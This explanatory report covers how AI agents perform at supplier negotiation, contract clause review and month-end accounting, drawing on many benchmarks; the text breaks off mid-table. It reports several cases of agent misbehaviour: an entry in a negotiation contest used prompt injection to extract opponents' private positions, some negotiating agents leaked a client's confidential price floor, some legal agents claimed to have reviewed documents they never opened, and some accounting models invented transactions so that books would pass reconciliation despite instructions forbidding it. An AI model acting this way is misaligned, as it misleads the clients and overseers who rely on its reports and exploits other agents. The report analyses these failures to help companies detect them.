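Agents could have avoided some of these errors by asking more questions later. Between 87% and 98% of their questions came before they had written any code to solve the problem. Of these early questions, 11% to 37% led to a confirmed fix, depending on the model. About 56% of the questions DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash asked after it had a first draft led to a fix, as did 71% of those Hy4 Preview asked while checking a complete plan. Late questions were rare and usually concerned a specific problem, which makes them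 easier to resolve, so simply postponing questions would not help. An agent should ask again when it finds a gap in its draft plan.

Even when the client answers, an agent can lose the information. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested 15 models on gathering requirements for a database tool. The simulated customer was based on a real project at a large company, and the agent had to discover 17 requirements through conversation or documents. Across all the runs, the customer disclosed 4,122 facts, and the agents left 874 of them (21.2%) out of their final documents. In one run, Grok 4.7 recovered 82% of the withheld facts but left out the limits on response time that the finished tool had to meet.

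An LLM judge decided which facts had survived, and a human audit agreed with its verdicts on the final documents only 71% of the time. The 21.2% is therefore a rough estimate, and it comes from a single software project. A loss of that size would still matter in purchasing. If each of the four limits in the laptop example had an independent 21.2% chance of disappearing, all four would reach the order only about 39% of the time (0.788⁴). A feasibility check based on the incomplete document would then approve an order that broke the missing limit. Sending the written requirements back to the requester before the agent contacts suppliers would catch some of these losses.

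### Negotiating with real suppliers

Companies have used software to negotiate with suppliers for several years. In an early pilot, Walmart used a chatbot from the software company Pactum to negotiate for goods and services such as shopping carts and fleet maintenance. ProcureCon Supply Chain, citing Harvard Business Review, reports that the chatbot reached agreements with 64% of the 100 small suppliers invited, against a target of 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average, and Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending covered by the deals.

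Later figures were higher. According to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, Pactum said Walmart had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once and saved 3% on average. About 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human. Pactum also says the industrial company Honeywell has run more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%.

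The benefit is plausible because human buyers often have no time for small contracts. Saving 1.5% on a $50,000 contract yields $750, which a few hours of staff time could use up. But Pactum has an interest in these numbers, and none of them measures how often the software accepted bad terms or agreed to something the supplier could not deliver. The Walmart figures show that automated negotiation can be useful, but they are older than current models.

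PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now use AI negotiators on a large scale. It also describes an MIT competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. Warm agents did better than ruthless ones, partly because opponents walked away from the ruthless ones. One successful entry used prompt injection to make opposing agents reveal their private positions. A company's negotiating agent may therefore face attacks in a supplier's messages as well as in its documents.

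### Deals that lose money

Agents can reach agreement in most negotiations and still make bad deals. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller bargained over quantity and total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, and both agents had instructions to reject any deal that would lose them money. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations.

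The weakest group of models, which included GPT-4o Mini, accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, never did. Each unit cost the seller 30, so a program could catch the seller's losses by checking whether the payment was less than 30 times the quantity. For example, a seller who accepted 1,700 for 60 units would lose 100. A company using a cheap model for many small contracts would need to run such a check on every deal.

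An agent can avoid a loss and still get a bad price. When the strongest models from different companies negotiated with each other, Gemini 3 Pro captured 67% of the joint profit as a buyer, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. The agents' instructions mattered even more. Of the variation in the split that the experiment could explain, 90% came from how patient each agent was told to be. Each agent knew the other's patience, which real negotiators rarely do, so the effect may be smaller in practice. But one line in an agent's instructions could still get a company a slightly worse deal on every contract, while its accounts showed a profit.

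### Agents with private information

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents represented different people or organisations and could not see each other's files. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. In October 2026 the researchers published a list of 20 types of failure in four groups: failing to find or use the right counterpart, working from mismatched records, relying on unchecked claims, and acting against the agent's own client or the rules of the exchange.

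They found no run in which an agent went back to a source unprompted to check another agent's factual claim. Noticing a contradiction did not always help. In one case, a shopper's agent needed eight tents, and the merchant's agent said only two were available until a delivery 18 days later. The shopper's agent pointed out that a public shipping list contradicted this. The merchant had 40 tents in stock, but its agent refused to say how many, and the shopper's agent ended the conversation without buying any.

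Agents also disclosed their clients' confidential information. After agreeing a commercial lease, a seller's agent sent the buyer's agent a copy of what it had filed, including the $350,000 minimum price it had been told to keep private. The leak came too late to change the price, but it would weaken the seller's position at the next renewal. Every check on the final contract passed because the leak was in the agents' messages.

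In 73 of 175 valid contract agreements (42%), a different deal would have helped at least one side without hurting the other. One seller's agent accepted a first offer of $17,400 because it was above the $16,000 minimum, although the agent's files listed another term that would have improved the deal. Such a loss is easy to miss, as in Anthropic's marketplace. Shekkizhar and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose failures, and they say their evidence shows which failures occur but not how common they are.

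A buyer can also lose money after negotiating well. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates a year of online retail with some dishonest suppliers, including some that charge for a full order but ship only part of it. In one run, GPT-5.5 placed 17 orders with suppliers of this type and never compared the warehouse stock with what it had ordered. Claude Opus 4.6 once asked one of them for a quote but never bought from it. No message showed the ordered and delivered quantities together, so an auditor reading only the negotiation would have seen a normal purchase. Counting the goods on arrival would have revealed the shortage on the first order.

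## Contract review tests that count missed clauses

If an agent reports five risky clauses in a supply agreement, its report doesn't show whether the agreement contains five or eight. Counting goods on arrival reveals a short delivery because the order lists the quantity, but a contract includes no count of its risky clauses.

Readers can look up a false statement, which is how journalists and opposing lawyers caught invented citations. *Risks of Gen AI*, a guide from the law firm KWM, points out that it is often easy to check what a model wrote but harder to find what it missed. Tools that search documents before answering add to this problem, because if the search doesn't return the right passage, the tool may report that no such clause exists.

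Language models are poor at noticing missing text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether they could identify what had been removed from a text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: models were good at spotting insertions, but their scores were on average 56.9% lower for removals. One suggested reason is that models work by relating pieces of text to each other, and a gap contains no text. The test used poems, number sequences and software changes, so the figure may be different for contracts.

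An agent can also read every clause correctly and fail to notice that the contract lacks one it needs. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites a dispute over a hotel and casino in which a missing waiver of consequential damages led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee in the contract. Most tests only measure whether an agent finds clauses that are present, because that is easier to grade.

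### 510 contracts with marked clauses

To count missed clauses, researchers need contracts in which someone has already marked every relevant clause. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) provides 510 contracts with 13,101 marked clauses in 41 categories, such as renewal terms, caps on liability and bans on competing. The contracts come from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so they are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than most. Law students marked the clauses after 70 to 100 hours of training, and three other annotators verified each mark. On average, the clauses for one category take up about 0.25% of a contract.

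In CUAD, a clause counts as found if the model's quotation has an overlap score of at least 0.5 with the marked clause. The score is the number of different words the two share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. If a marked clause has 20 different words and the model quotes 15 of them and nothing else, the score is 0.75. If the model quotes a whole page that contains all 20 words among 100 different ones, the score is 0.2 and the clause counts as missed. Later tests on the same contracts use other rules, so their miss rates are not directly comparable.

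*LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tests, left CUAD out partly because its annotators were inconsistent about how much text to mark. For example, they sometimes marked only a company's name and sometimes a whole sentence defining the parties. Researchers still use the contracts, and *AppSci-Bench* (2026) took 50 of them for a compliance review task in November 2026.

### Wrong answers of "no related clause"

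*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, August 2025) tested four commercial and 15 open models on the 102 CUAD contracts reserved for testing. Each category had a question, such as whether either party's liability is uncapped, and the model had to quote the sentences that answered it or reply "no related clause". About 30% of the questions had a relevant clause.

The researchers measured how often a model replied "no related clause" when there was one. Their definition does not say clearly whether this rate is a share of all questions or only of those with a clause. It must be the latter, because one model's rate was 30.6%, and fewer than 30.6% of the questions had a clause.

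The researchers also graded more strictly, counting a clause as found only if the model quoted all of the marked text. They report two scores that combine precision, *P*, with the share of clauses found, *R*: F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and F2 = 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*). Both run from 0 to 1, and *R* can be calculated from them, since 1/*R* = (5/F2 − 2/F1)/3. GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.641 and an F2 of 0.672, so *R* is about 0.69, and the model failed to quote about 31% of the clauses in full. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation, which assumes that the researchers pooled all the questions.

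| Model | "No related clause" when one exists | F1 | Clauses not quoted in full | False alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 0.188 | 69% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 0.497 | 29% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 0.523 | 38% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 0.641 | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.2% | 0.644 | 30% | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B AWQ | 30.6% | 0.475 | 65% | 6% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, never overlooked a clause completely, but only because it nearly always quoted something. Among these six models, those that seldom answered "no related clause" generally raised more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.1% rate of overlooked clauses therefore reflects how often it quoted text as well as how well it read contracts. The GPT-4.1 models had the best balance between overlooked clauses and false alarms, although they overlooked about six times as many clauses as Gemini.

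Quoting only part of a clause is less dangerous than wrongly answering "no related clause", because the reader can look up the rest. But the missing part may contain an important exception.

A low miss rate can require a lot of extra reading. In *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, Tekin (2026) set an older specialised model to catch 90% of the marked passages in a sample of contracts. On the 102 test contracts, it caught 82.2% and returned about 11 irrelevant extracts for every passage it found.

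### Missed clauses in 1,000 contracts

Tekin counts 1,244 questions with a relevant clause in the 102 test contracts, or about 12 per contract. At that rate, 1,000 contracts would have about 12,000 relevant clauses, and an agent with a 2.5% miss rate would overlook about 300 of them. If the misses were independent, a given contract would have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.975¹²) of at least one missed clause.

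The misses are probably not independent. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 on the governing law and the names of the parties, but close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice period for stopping a renewal. If the 300 misses fell in 100 unusual contracts, three in each, only 10% of contracts would be affected instead of 26%. The company would still have overlooked 300 clauses, more of them in categories where a mistake is expensive. For instance, overlooking a notice period can commit the company to another term.

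### Newer models and legal agents

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models on all 510 contracts, three times each. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for 12 independent clauses.

| Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Contracts with at least one miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | 85.6% | 42% |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.8% | 13.4% | 87.5% | 75% |
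| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 88.3% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.0% | 7.7% | 89.0% | 91% |

Llama 3.3 70B had the highest accuracy despite the highest miss rate, because most questions have no relevant clause. It missed 52.8% of the clauses about amounts, such as caps on liability.

GPT-5.2 missed a larger share of clauses in Yadav and Gurugubelli's test than GPT-4.1 did in ContractEval. This doesn't show that newer models are worse, because Yadav and Gurugubelli used more contracts and asked about all 41 categories in a single request, which may have led the models to skip some.

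Even when a model found the right clause, it often misreported the content. An LLM judge found that 51% to 57% of each model's answers about the clauses it had found contradicted the marked text. The judge was strict, failing any answer that dropped a condition, and nobody checked its verdicts against a lawyer's. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 32B had nearly the same error rate, but Qwen3 32B more often left conditions out, while GPT-5.2 more often added conditions that were not in the contract. A reviewer who reads the quoted clause can strike out an invented condition, but has to go back to the contract to notice a missing one.

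Agents that handle whole legal matters also leave things out. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) ran agents on 1,251 simulated matters, each with a set of documents and typically 57 requirements for the finished work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code met 82.8% of all requirements but completed only 11.8% of the matters in full. In the runs with GPT-5.5, missing facts were the largest named cause of failure. Some agents claimed to have covered documents they had never opened.

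The same gap appears in *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests legal research instead of contract review. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, answering 42.9% of the questions completely. Across the models, answers lacked at least one of the most important points on 29.5% of questions.

### Contradictions planted in contracts

Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested whether models notice flaws in the contract itself. For their CLAUSE benchmark, published in November 2025, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to insert flaws into contracts from CUAD and from ContractNLI, which contains mainly non-disclosure agreements. This produced more than 7,500 altered contracts.

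The flaws are ambiguity, omission, misused terms, broken structure and inconsistency. Each can conflict with either another part of the contract or the law, which makes ten types. For example, one section may require a company to store data for five years while another requires it to delete the data within two. Three language-processing researchers checked a sample of the flaws and accepted 98.58% of them. A legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic, but the researchers who judged individual flaws were not lawyers.

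In the simplest task, the model received the original contract and the altered one and answered yes or no to whether there was a discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed few flaws, flagging 90% to 96% of the altered CUAD contracts depending on the type of flaw, but its precision was only 48% to 50%. Its scores imply that it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered contracts, so its answers barely distinguished the two groups. None of the four models tested, including GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, exceeded 55% accuracy on any type of flaw in the CUAD contracts. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, since a negotiated contract can contain contradictions that nobody planted.

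The models also had to locate the flaws and explain them. LLM judges gave the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. When a flaw violated a law, the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time.

### Gaps in the clauses that models write

Companies also use models to draft contracts, and a model can leave an essential part out of its own clause. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, published in September 2026, asked four small models for 22 kinds of clause. Each request targeted one of 34 failure modes, and the contracts were with businesses, consumers or government bodies. The failure modes fall into eight families:

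- legal invalidity
- breach of regulations
- poor fit with the situation
- incompleteness
- badly allocated risk
- internal inconsistency
- ambiguity
- untrustworthy content

One draft from GPT-5.4 Nano capped the provider's liability at the fees paid but left out the usual exceptions for fraud, breaches of confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property. Qwen 3.5 Flash wrote that the parties would resolve disputes "appropriately", without naming a court, a governing law or a procedure. Both clauses are grammatical and would pass a quick reading.

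Three LLM judges scored each draft on nine aspects, and the worst score became the overall result. With an average, good grammar could have made up for a missing exception. Of 8,869 drafts, 23.9% were ready to use, 36.3% were ambiguous or risky, and 22.9% were highly problematic. Drafts for consumer contracts did worst, with 27.2% highly problematic. GPT-5.4 Nano had the smallest share of drafts in the two worst grades, at 12.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the largest, at 27.9%.

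These shares probably overstate the problem in ordinary drafting, because the researchers designed the requests to provoke failures. They also graded the drafts without applying any particular country's law, although the same exclusion of liability can be valid in one country and void in another. Humans reviewed only about a tenth of the drafts, and one of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also one of the models tested.

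### The missing comparison with lawyers

ContractEval tested no junior legal assistants, although it compares the best models to them. The CLAUSE benchmark and LegalHalluLens did not have lawyers review the same contracts either, so their results cannot show whether a company would miss fewer clauses if people did the review. CUAD's procedure suggests that one trained reader is not enough, since three others had to verify each mark.

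The nearest evidence on human reviewers comes from medicine. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed clinical notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as false statements. If lawyers are similar, a human check would add something that a second model does not. But a clinical note is much shorter than a hundred-page contract, and a tired reader may skip pages.

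### Finding missed clauses in daily use

A company can give the agent a fixed list of clause types and require an exact quotation or the word "absent" for each. A program can then reject any report with a blank item or a quotation that does not appear in the contract. Models still missed clauses in ContractEval, which used a similar format, but the format records each miss as a specific "absent" answer that someone can check.

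Fox and colleagues provide evidence that specific questions work better than a general request to find what is missing. They removed, added or changed a fact in clinical notes, then asked LLM judges to score the correct and flawed versions. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or changed, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs when one had been removed. Guessing would give 50%.

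Detection improved when a model listed the facts from the consultation and checked the note for each one. One version caught only 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. Another caught only 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Contracts may be easier to check, because a company can write its list of required clauses once, while each consultation needs a new list of facts.

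Geng and Liu added written procedures, search tools and a final audit to their legal agents. With GPT-5.5, the share of matters completed in full rose from 3.8% to 11.0%, and the share of requirements failed because of missing facts fell from 4.7% to 2.7%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent met more individual requirements, but the share of matters completed in full barely changed. They added all the controls together, so it is unknown how much the checklists contributed to the improvement.

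A second, independent review could help much more in theory. If two models each missed 2.5% of clauses independently, and a lawyer read everything that either one found, both would miss only about eight of the 12,000 clauses. The lawyer would also have to read more false alarms, since two models with a 20% false alarm rate each would have a combined rate of 36%.

Similar models probably overlook many of the same clauses. Yadav and Gurugubelli had one model, Gemma 4 26B, play several roles, including a sceptic that challenged each finding and a verifier that searched the contract again. False alarms fell by 45%, from 524 to 287, but the miss rate fell only from 15.8% to 14.4%, partly because the system accepted a new clause only if both the debate and the verifier supported it. A company more worried about misses should accept a clause that either review finds, and use models from different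 developers.

Another check is to plant known clauses in copies of real contracts and count how many the agent reports. The test set also needs unaltered copies, because otherwise an agent that flags almost everything, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, would score very well. Testing whether an agent notices a deleted clause is harder. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The others often failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere. A contract can likewise state a liability cap in both the main text and a schedule.

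Good results on planted problems may also not carry over to real reviews. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a Japanese legal model whose ability to spot planted problems did not transfer to checklists based on official commentary. Those checklists focused on consequences for start-ups, such as how a clause would affect a later sale of the company. A company should therefore have its own lawyers choose the test clauses.

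Finally, a lawyer can reread a sample of the contracts for which the agent answered "absent". Users check the clauses an agent quotes, but have little reason to open a contract to confirm that a clause is absent. At a 2.5% miss rate and 12 relevant clauses out of 41, only about 1% of "absent" answers would be wrong, so finding many errors would require a large random sample.

Sampling "absent" answers by clause type is more efficient. In the CUAD test set, 83 of the 102 contracts have a governing law clause. With a 2.5% miss rate and no false alarms, about one in ten "absent" answers for governing law would be wrong. Only one contract requires a company to deposit its source code with a third party, so at the same miss rate, about one in 4,000 "absent" answers for that clause would be wrong.

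However, rare clauses can have a much higher miss rate. Tekin's model had no examples of source code deposits to set its threshold with, so it returned nothing for that category in any of the 102 contracts. It raised no false alarms but missed all five passages in the one contract that had them. Checking a small sample of "absent" answers would probably have missed that contract, but planting a single source code deposit clause would have exposed the problem.

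## Finance tests: ledger errors and anomaly flags without reasons

Unlike contracts, accounts have a built-in check. A bookkeeper enters each transaction as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another, so the totals don't match if either entry is missing. At the end of the month, the ledger must also match outside records such as bank statements. But an agent can pass both checks with wrong entries, and some have done so by making entries up.

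### A year of books at a real company

In summer 2025 Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, which tested whether language models could close a real company's books month after month. Closing the books means making the ledger agree with the bank statements, what customers owe and what the company owes its suppliers. Penrose used a year of financial data from the company, which sold software subscriptions and had millions of dollars in revenue, and compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant (CPA).

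*The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (Public Accountant, 2025) quotes results in which the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later in the year, overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Some models could not close even one month. Lee's *AI In Accounting* adds that the models tended to fall back on cash accounting, which records income when the money arrives. If a customer pays $12,000 in January for a year's subscription, cash accounting reports all $12,000 as January income, although the company has earned only $1,000 by the end of the month.

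Errors accumulated because each month started from the previous month's balances. The models also recorded some transactions before understanding the source data, then had trouble undoing the entries.

Penrose ran reconciliation checks on the models' work, and the models often passed them even though their books were wrong. According to passages from Penrose's report quoted by commenters on frontpage, a site that copies a technology forum, models invented transactions or pulled in unrelated ones until the numbers agreed, although their instructions explicitly prohibited this.

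Suppose the bank statement ends at $100,000 and the ledger at $98,800 because the agent overlooked a customer's $1,200 payment. If the agent invents a $1,200 sale, the ledger matches the bank, but revenue is now $1,200 too high and the customer still appears to owe the money. Accountants call this a plug entry, and human bookkeepers make them too. Next month's bank reconciliation will not reveal the mistake because the two balances still agree, though the customer might reveal it after receiving a reminder for a bill already paid. Leaving the $1,200 difference unexplained would have been much more useful, because a person could then see that something was missing.

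### Month-end work in 2026

AccountingBench covered one company, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) is a broader test, with 160 tasks set at the end of a month in ten simulated companies. For each task, the agent gets a short request, has to find the relevant files (7.5 on average), and reports its answer. An LLM judge grades the answer against a list of requirements, and its verdicts matched those of accountants 97.1% of the time.

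Claude Fable 5 did best of the nine models, meeting 56.4% of the requirements. Each model attempted every task eight times, and none got more than 21.5% of the tasks fully right at least once, or more than 2.6% fully right all eight times. For 93 of the tasks, no model was fully right on any attempt. Newer models have similar trouble with tax work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached a 95% score in only 10.8% of attempts.

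These results probably understate how well agents handle ordinary month-end work, because Benchek and colleagues built the test from companies whose tasks three earlier models had done poorly. A later leaderboard, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, lists a top score of 71.5%, but it uses a different set of 100 tasks, so the increase does not measure progress. Mercor, which created the test with the finance software company Ramp, also sells training data to AI developers.

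In one sample task, a law firm pays some costs for its clients and expects to recover them. Such a cost is an asset until the client repays it, but the firm had wrongly booked $23,500 in outside lawyers' fees as its own expense. The agent, running on Muse Spark 1.1, compared the ledger of client costs with the matching account in the main books. Both showed zero, so it reported that they agreed and that the books needed no correction. Both were zero because the $23,500 was missing from each. The agent had found the lawyers' bills but never opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the fees.

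The researchers used an LLM judge to classify 74 weak runs by the top three models and found no tool errors. Reasoning errors made up between 59% and 79% of each model's failures. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. In seven cases, the agent calculated a correct figure and then dropped or contradicted it later in the task. Better harnesses may not help much with such errors. A harness modelled on Ramp's own raised scores by an average of only 1.2 percentage points.

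Spending more did not guarantee a better answer either. With a limit of $50 per task, Claude Fable 5 cost $32.36 on average and Muse Spark 1.1 cost $5.25, yet their scores were within four points of each other. Under any fixed limit, models tended to score lower on the tasks that cost them more, probably because those tasks were harder. An unusually expensive run may therefore be worth checking.

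### Agents that beat accountants

Mercor has also published a test with the opposite result. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants*, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts at four month-end scenarios, while 12 CPAs with an average of 5.5 years' experience scored 37%. Their individual scores ranged from zero to almost 90%.

The type of task explains much of the contrast. In the four scenarios, the agent had to extract specific details from documents, do some arithmetic and produce a table of results, all under strict instructions. In APEX-Accounting, the agent must decide which documents matter and which accounting treatment applies. An agent may well be better than a junior accountant at the first kind of task and still be unreliable at the second.

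Accountants outperform agents by a smaller margin on longer professional documents. *FinProBench* (2026) graded finance professionals' real work and three agents' versions of it against standards drawn from other documents of the same type. The professionals averaged 73.7, and the agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3. The human version was best on only eight of the 20 tasks. For a company deciding whether to use an agent, the right comparison is therefore human work rather than perfection, although the averages do not show whose mistakes cost more.

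### Right amounts in the wrong accounts

Agents now seldom enter a wrong amount in a ledger, but they often choose the wrong account. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), published in September, graded 4,248 runs on accounting for digital assets. At least one entry went to the wrong account in 2,328 runs (55%), and a wrong amount appeared in 198 (5%). In most of the runs with a wrong account, the agent wrote the right number of lines but substituted one account for another. Debits still equal credits after such a swap, so checking that the ledger balances does not reveal the error.

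In *MBABench-2.0* (October 2026), a spreadsheet test, the best agent got 59% of the harder financial modelling tasks right. Misreading or poor professional judgement caused 85% of the wrong attempts by agents running Claude and GPT models, compared with 52% for agents running other models, which made many more errors in building the spreadsheet. When one question asked for the cash-flow movement, 26.4 million, seven agents gave the company's balance of share capital, 933.6 million. That balance was in the same accounts, so a reviewer who only checked that the figure existed would have accepted it.

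An agent can also cite a real document that does not support the entry. In a payroll task in *Interlock* (2026), the small open model Qwen3.6-27B marked a $35 refund as authorised, citing an approval that covered only a correction to working hours.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on sets of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from simulated companies. The models had to produce journal entries, cite the documents supporting each one, and prepare a final balance sheet. Of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the correct accounts and amount, 52% cited the wrong documents. A stronger instruction to cite carefully lowered that share by 1.4 points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4 points, so the model's main difficulty was choosing between similar documents.

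GPT-5 got 46% of complete balance sheets exactly right, the highest share of any model tested. Several other models wrote better entries than their balance sheets suggested. DeepSeek Chat's balance sheets were right only 6.7% of the time, but this rose to 47.3% when a program added up the model's entries. Companies can avoid these addition errors by having their accounting software total the entries.

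The researchers then used the program to show the models where their balance sheets disagreed with their entries. After one chance to revise, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for three models. But some test cases contained contradictory documents, and the right response was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. With the feedback, the share of these contradictions that Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified fell by 52 points. There were only 23 such cases, so the drop amounts to about 12 of them, and smaller drops for Qwen 3 235B (17 points) and Gemini 3 Flash (13 points) could be chance. Still, the pattern resembles what Penrose saw. Telling a model only that its totals disagree can encourage it to make them agree. It would be safer to have the agent report contradictions between the documents before showing it the differences in the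 totals.

### Ten finance questions at an online marketplace

Finance teams also use agents to answer questions such as why revenue changed. Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, studied an internal agent of this kind at a large online marketplace. Their September 2026 case study used 50 questions from five business areas. They ran each question three times with a fast model and three times with a slower reasoning model, neither of which they name, for a total of 300 runs. They sort failures by where in the work they occur:

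| Part of the work | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Interpreting the question | Wrong measure, scope or customer segment |
| Choosing the source | Wrong table or wrong definition of a measure |
| Running the query | Wrong period, filter or link between tables |
| Analytical method | A required breakdown is missing |
| Drawing conclusions | A claim about causes without evidence |
| Matching answer to data | A plausible number that is wrong or contradicts the query result |
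| Repeating the work | Different tables, numbers or explanations each time |

Only the ten finance questions had complete reference answers, which gave the correct method as well as the result. For one question, the agent had to compare first-quarter revenue with the previous year's. In one run, the reasoning model's headline figures were within about 0.3% of the correct ones, but it had used the wrong table and had not split revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project. The split matters because revenue can rise 10% when a company gains customers, or when it loses customers and charges the rest more. Judged by final answers alone, all 30 of the reasoning model's finance runs looked complete and plausible, but it used a table other than the approved one in 15 of them and skipped the required breakdown in 27.

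The reasoning model was more useful than the fast one, which gave up early in 73% of its runs. However, on 41 of the 50 questions, the reasoning model changed which tables it used or how it interpreted the question between runs, so a manager who asked twice could get two coherent but different explanations.

Ten questions are too few for precise rates. If the three runs of each question always had the same result, the 50% for table choice would be based on ten independent observations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81%. The company's own staff wrote the reference answers, and another business would have different tables. The case study is better evidence that a wrong method can produce a close number than of how often that happens.

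### How a detector scores a transaction

Many of these errors leave entries that look ordinary, so companies also use anomaly detectors, programs that score how unusual a transaction is. The simplest kind compares one number with its history. If a supplier's invoices average $2,000 with a standard deviation of $200, a $3,000 invoice is five standard deviations above the average. Other detectors combine many fields, such as the amount, the supplier, the time of entry and the bank account. An isolation forest, for example, repeatedly splits the transactions, using a random field and a random value each time. Unusual transactions tend to be separated from the rest after only a few splits, and the fewer splits a transaction needs, the higher its score.

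An accountant who sees an anomaly score of 0.97 knows that few transactions look stranger, but not whether the amount, the account or the time was responsible, or whether anything is wrong. An annual insurance payment, for example, is unusual but correct. A detector that scores each invoice by itself may well miss a duplicate, because the duplicate looks as ordinary as the original.

Companies were paying invoices twice long before they had AI agents. Trustmi, which sells software to prevent payment errors and fraud, reviewed a year of records from a global enterprise and found about 85 probable duplicates, according to *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026). The company had paid 59 of them twice, and the second payments totaled roughly $560,000. In 61% of the double payments, the two invoice numbers differed slightly, for instance by an added letter, and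 eight in ten had passed the company's standard check against a purchase order. The 59 cases are still only probable duplicates, and the company may have recovered some of the money. The article does not attribute the duplicates to AI agents. Trustmi also claims to have stopped $5 billion in errors among $240 billion of payments, but it is advertising its own product.

### One million invoices

Suppose a company receives a million invoices a year and 1,000 of them (0.1%) contain errors. Its detector flags 95% of the invoices with errors and 2% of the correct ones.

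| | Wrong invoice | Correct invoice | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 20,930 flagged invoices, 950 contain real errors, a precision of about 4.5%, so an accountant would open about 22 flagged invoices for each real error. At ten minutes per flag, the review would take almost 3,500 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for two people.

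Catching every wrong invoice would raise precision only to 4.8%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%. Excluding known harmless patterns, as Trustmi did with recurring monthly charges, can reduce false alarms. Giving a clear reason for each flag could also save time. If it cut the average review from ten minutes to two, the same 20,930 flags would take about 700 hours to review.

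### What a usable reason contains

A usable reason includes the rule or comparison that triggered the flag, the records compared, and the evidence that would clear it. For a suspected duplicate, it could read: "Invoice 4471-A has the same supplier, amount and purchase order as invoice 4471, which we paid on 5 March. The warehouse recorded one delivery. A second delivery note would clear this flag." An accountant can check each part and tell when the reason is wrong.

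Finance chiefs ask for something similar. In The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Kenneth Paqvalén of Aptitude Software, which sells accounting technology, wants to trace an AI system's output back to the transaction and the accounting rule behind it.

Recording the reason for each flag also helps a company improve the detector. If 6,000 of the 20,930 flags came from a rule about invoices entered at weekends, and only three of those were real errors, the company could drop the rule. With scores alone, it could only raise the threshold for every kind of invoice, and would miss some real errors.

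### Explaining a score after the fact

Detectors that combine many fields have no single rule to report. Feature attribution is a way of dividing such a score among the fields that produced it. A common version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose a detector scores an invoice with a high amount and a new bank account at 90 out of 100, and gives these scores when one or both fields have their usual values:

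| Amount | Bank account | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Usual | Usual | 10 |
| High | Usual | 30 |
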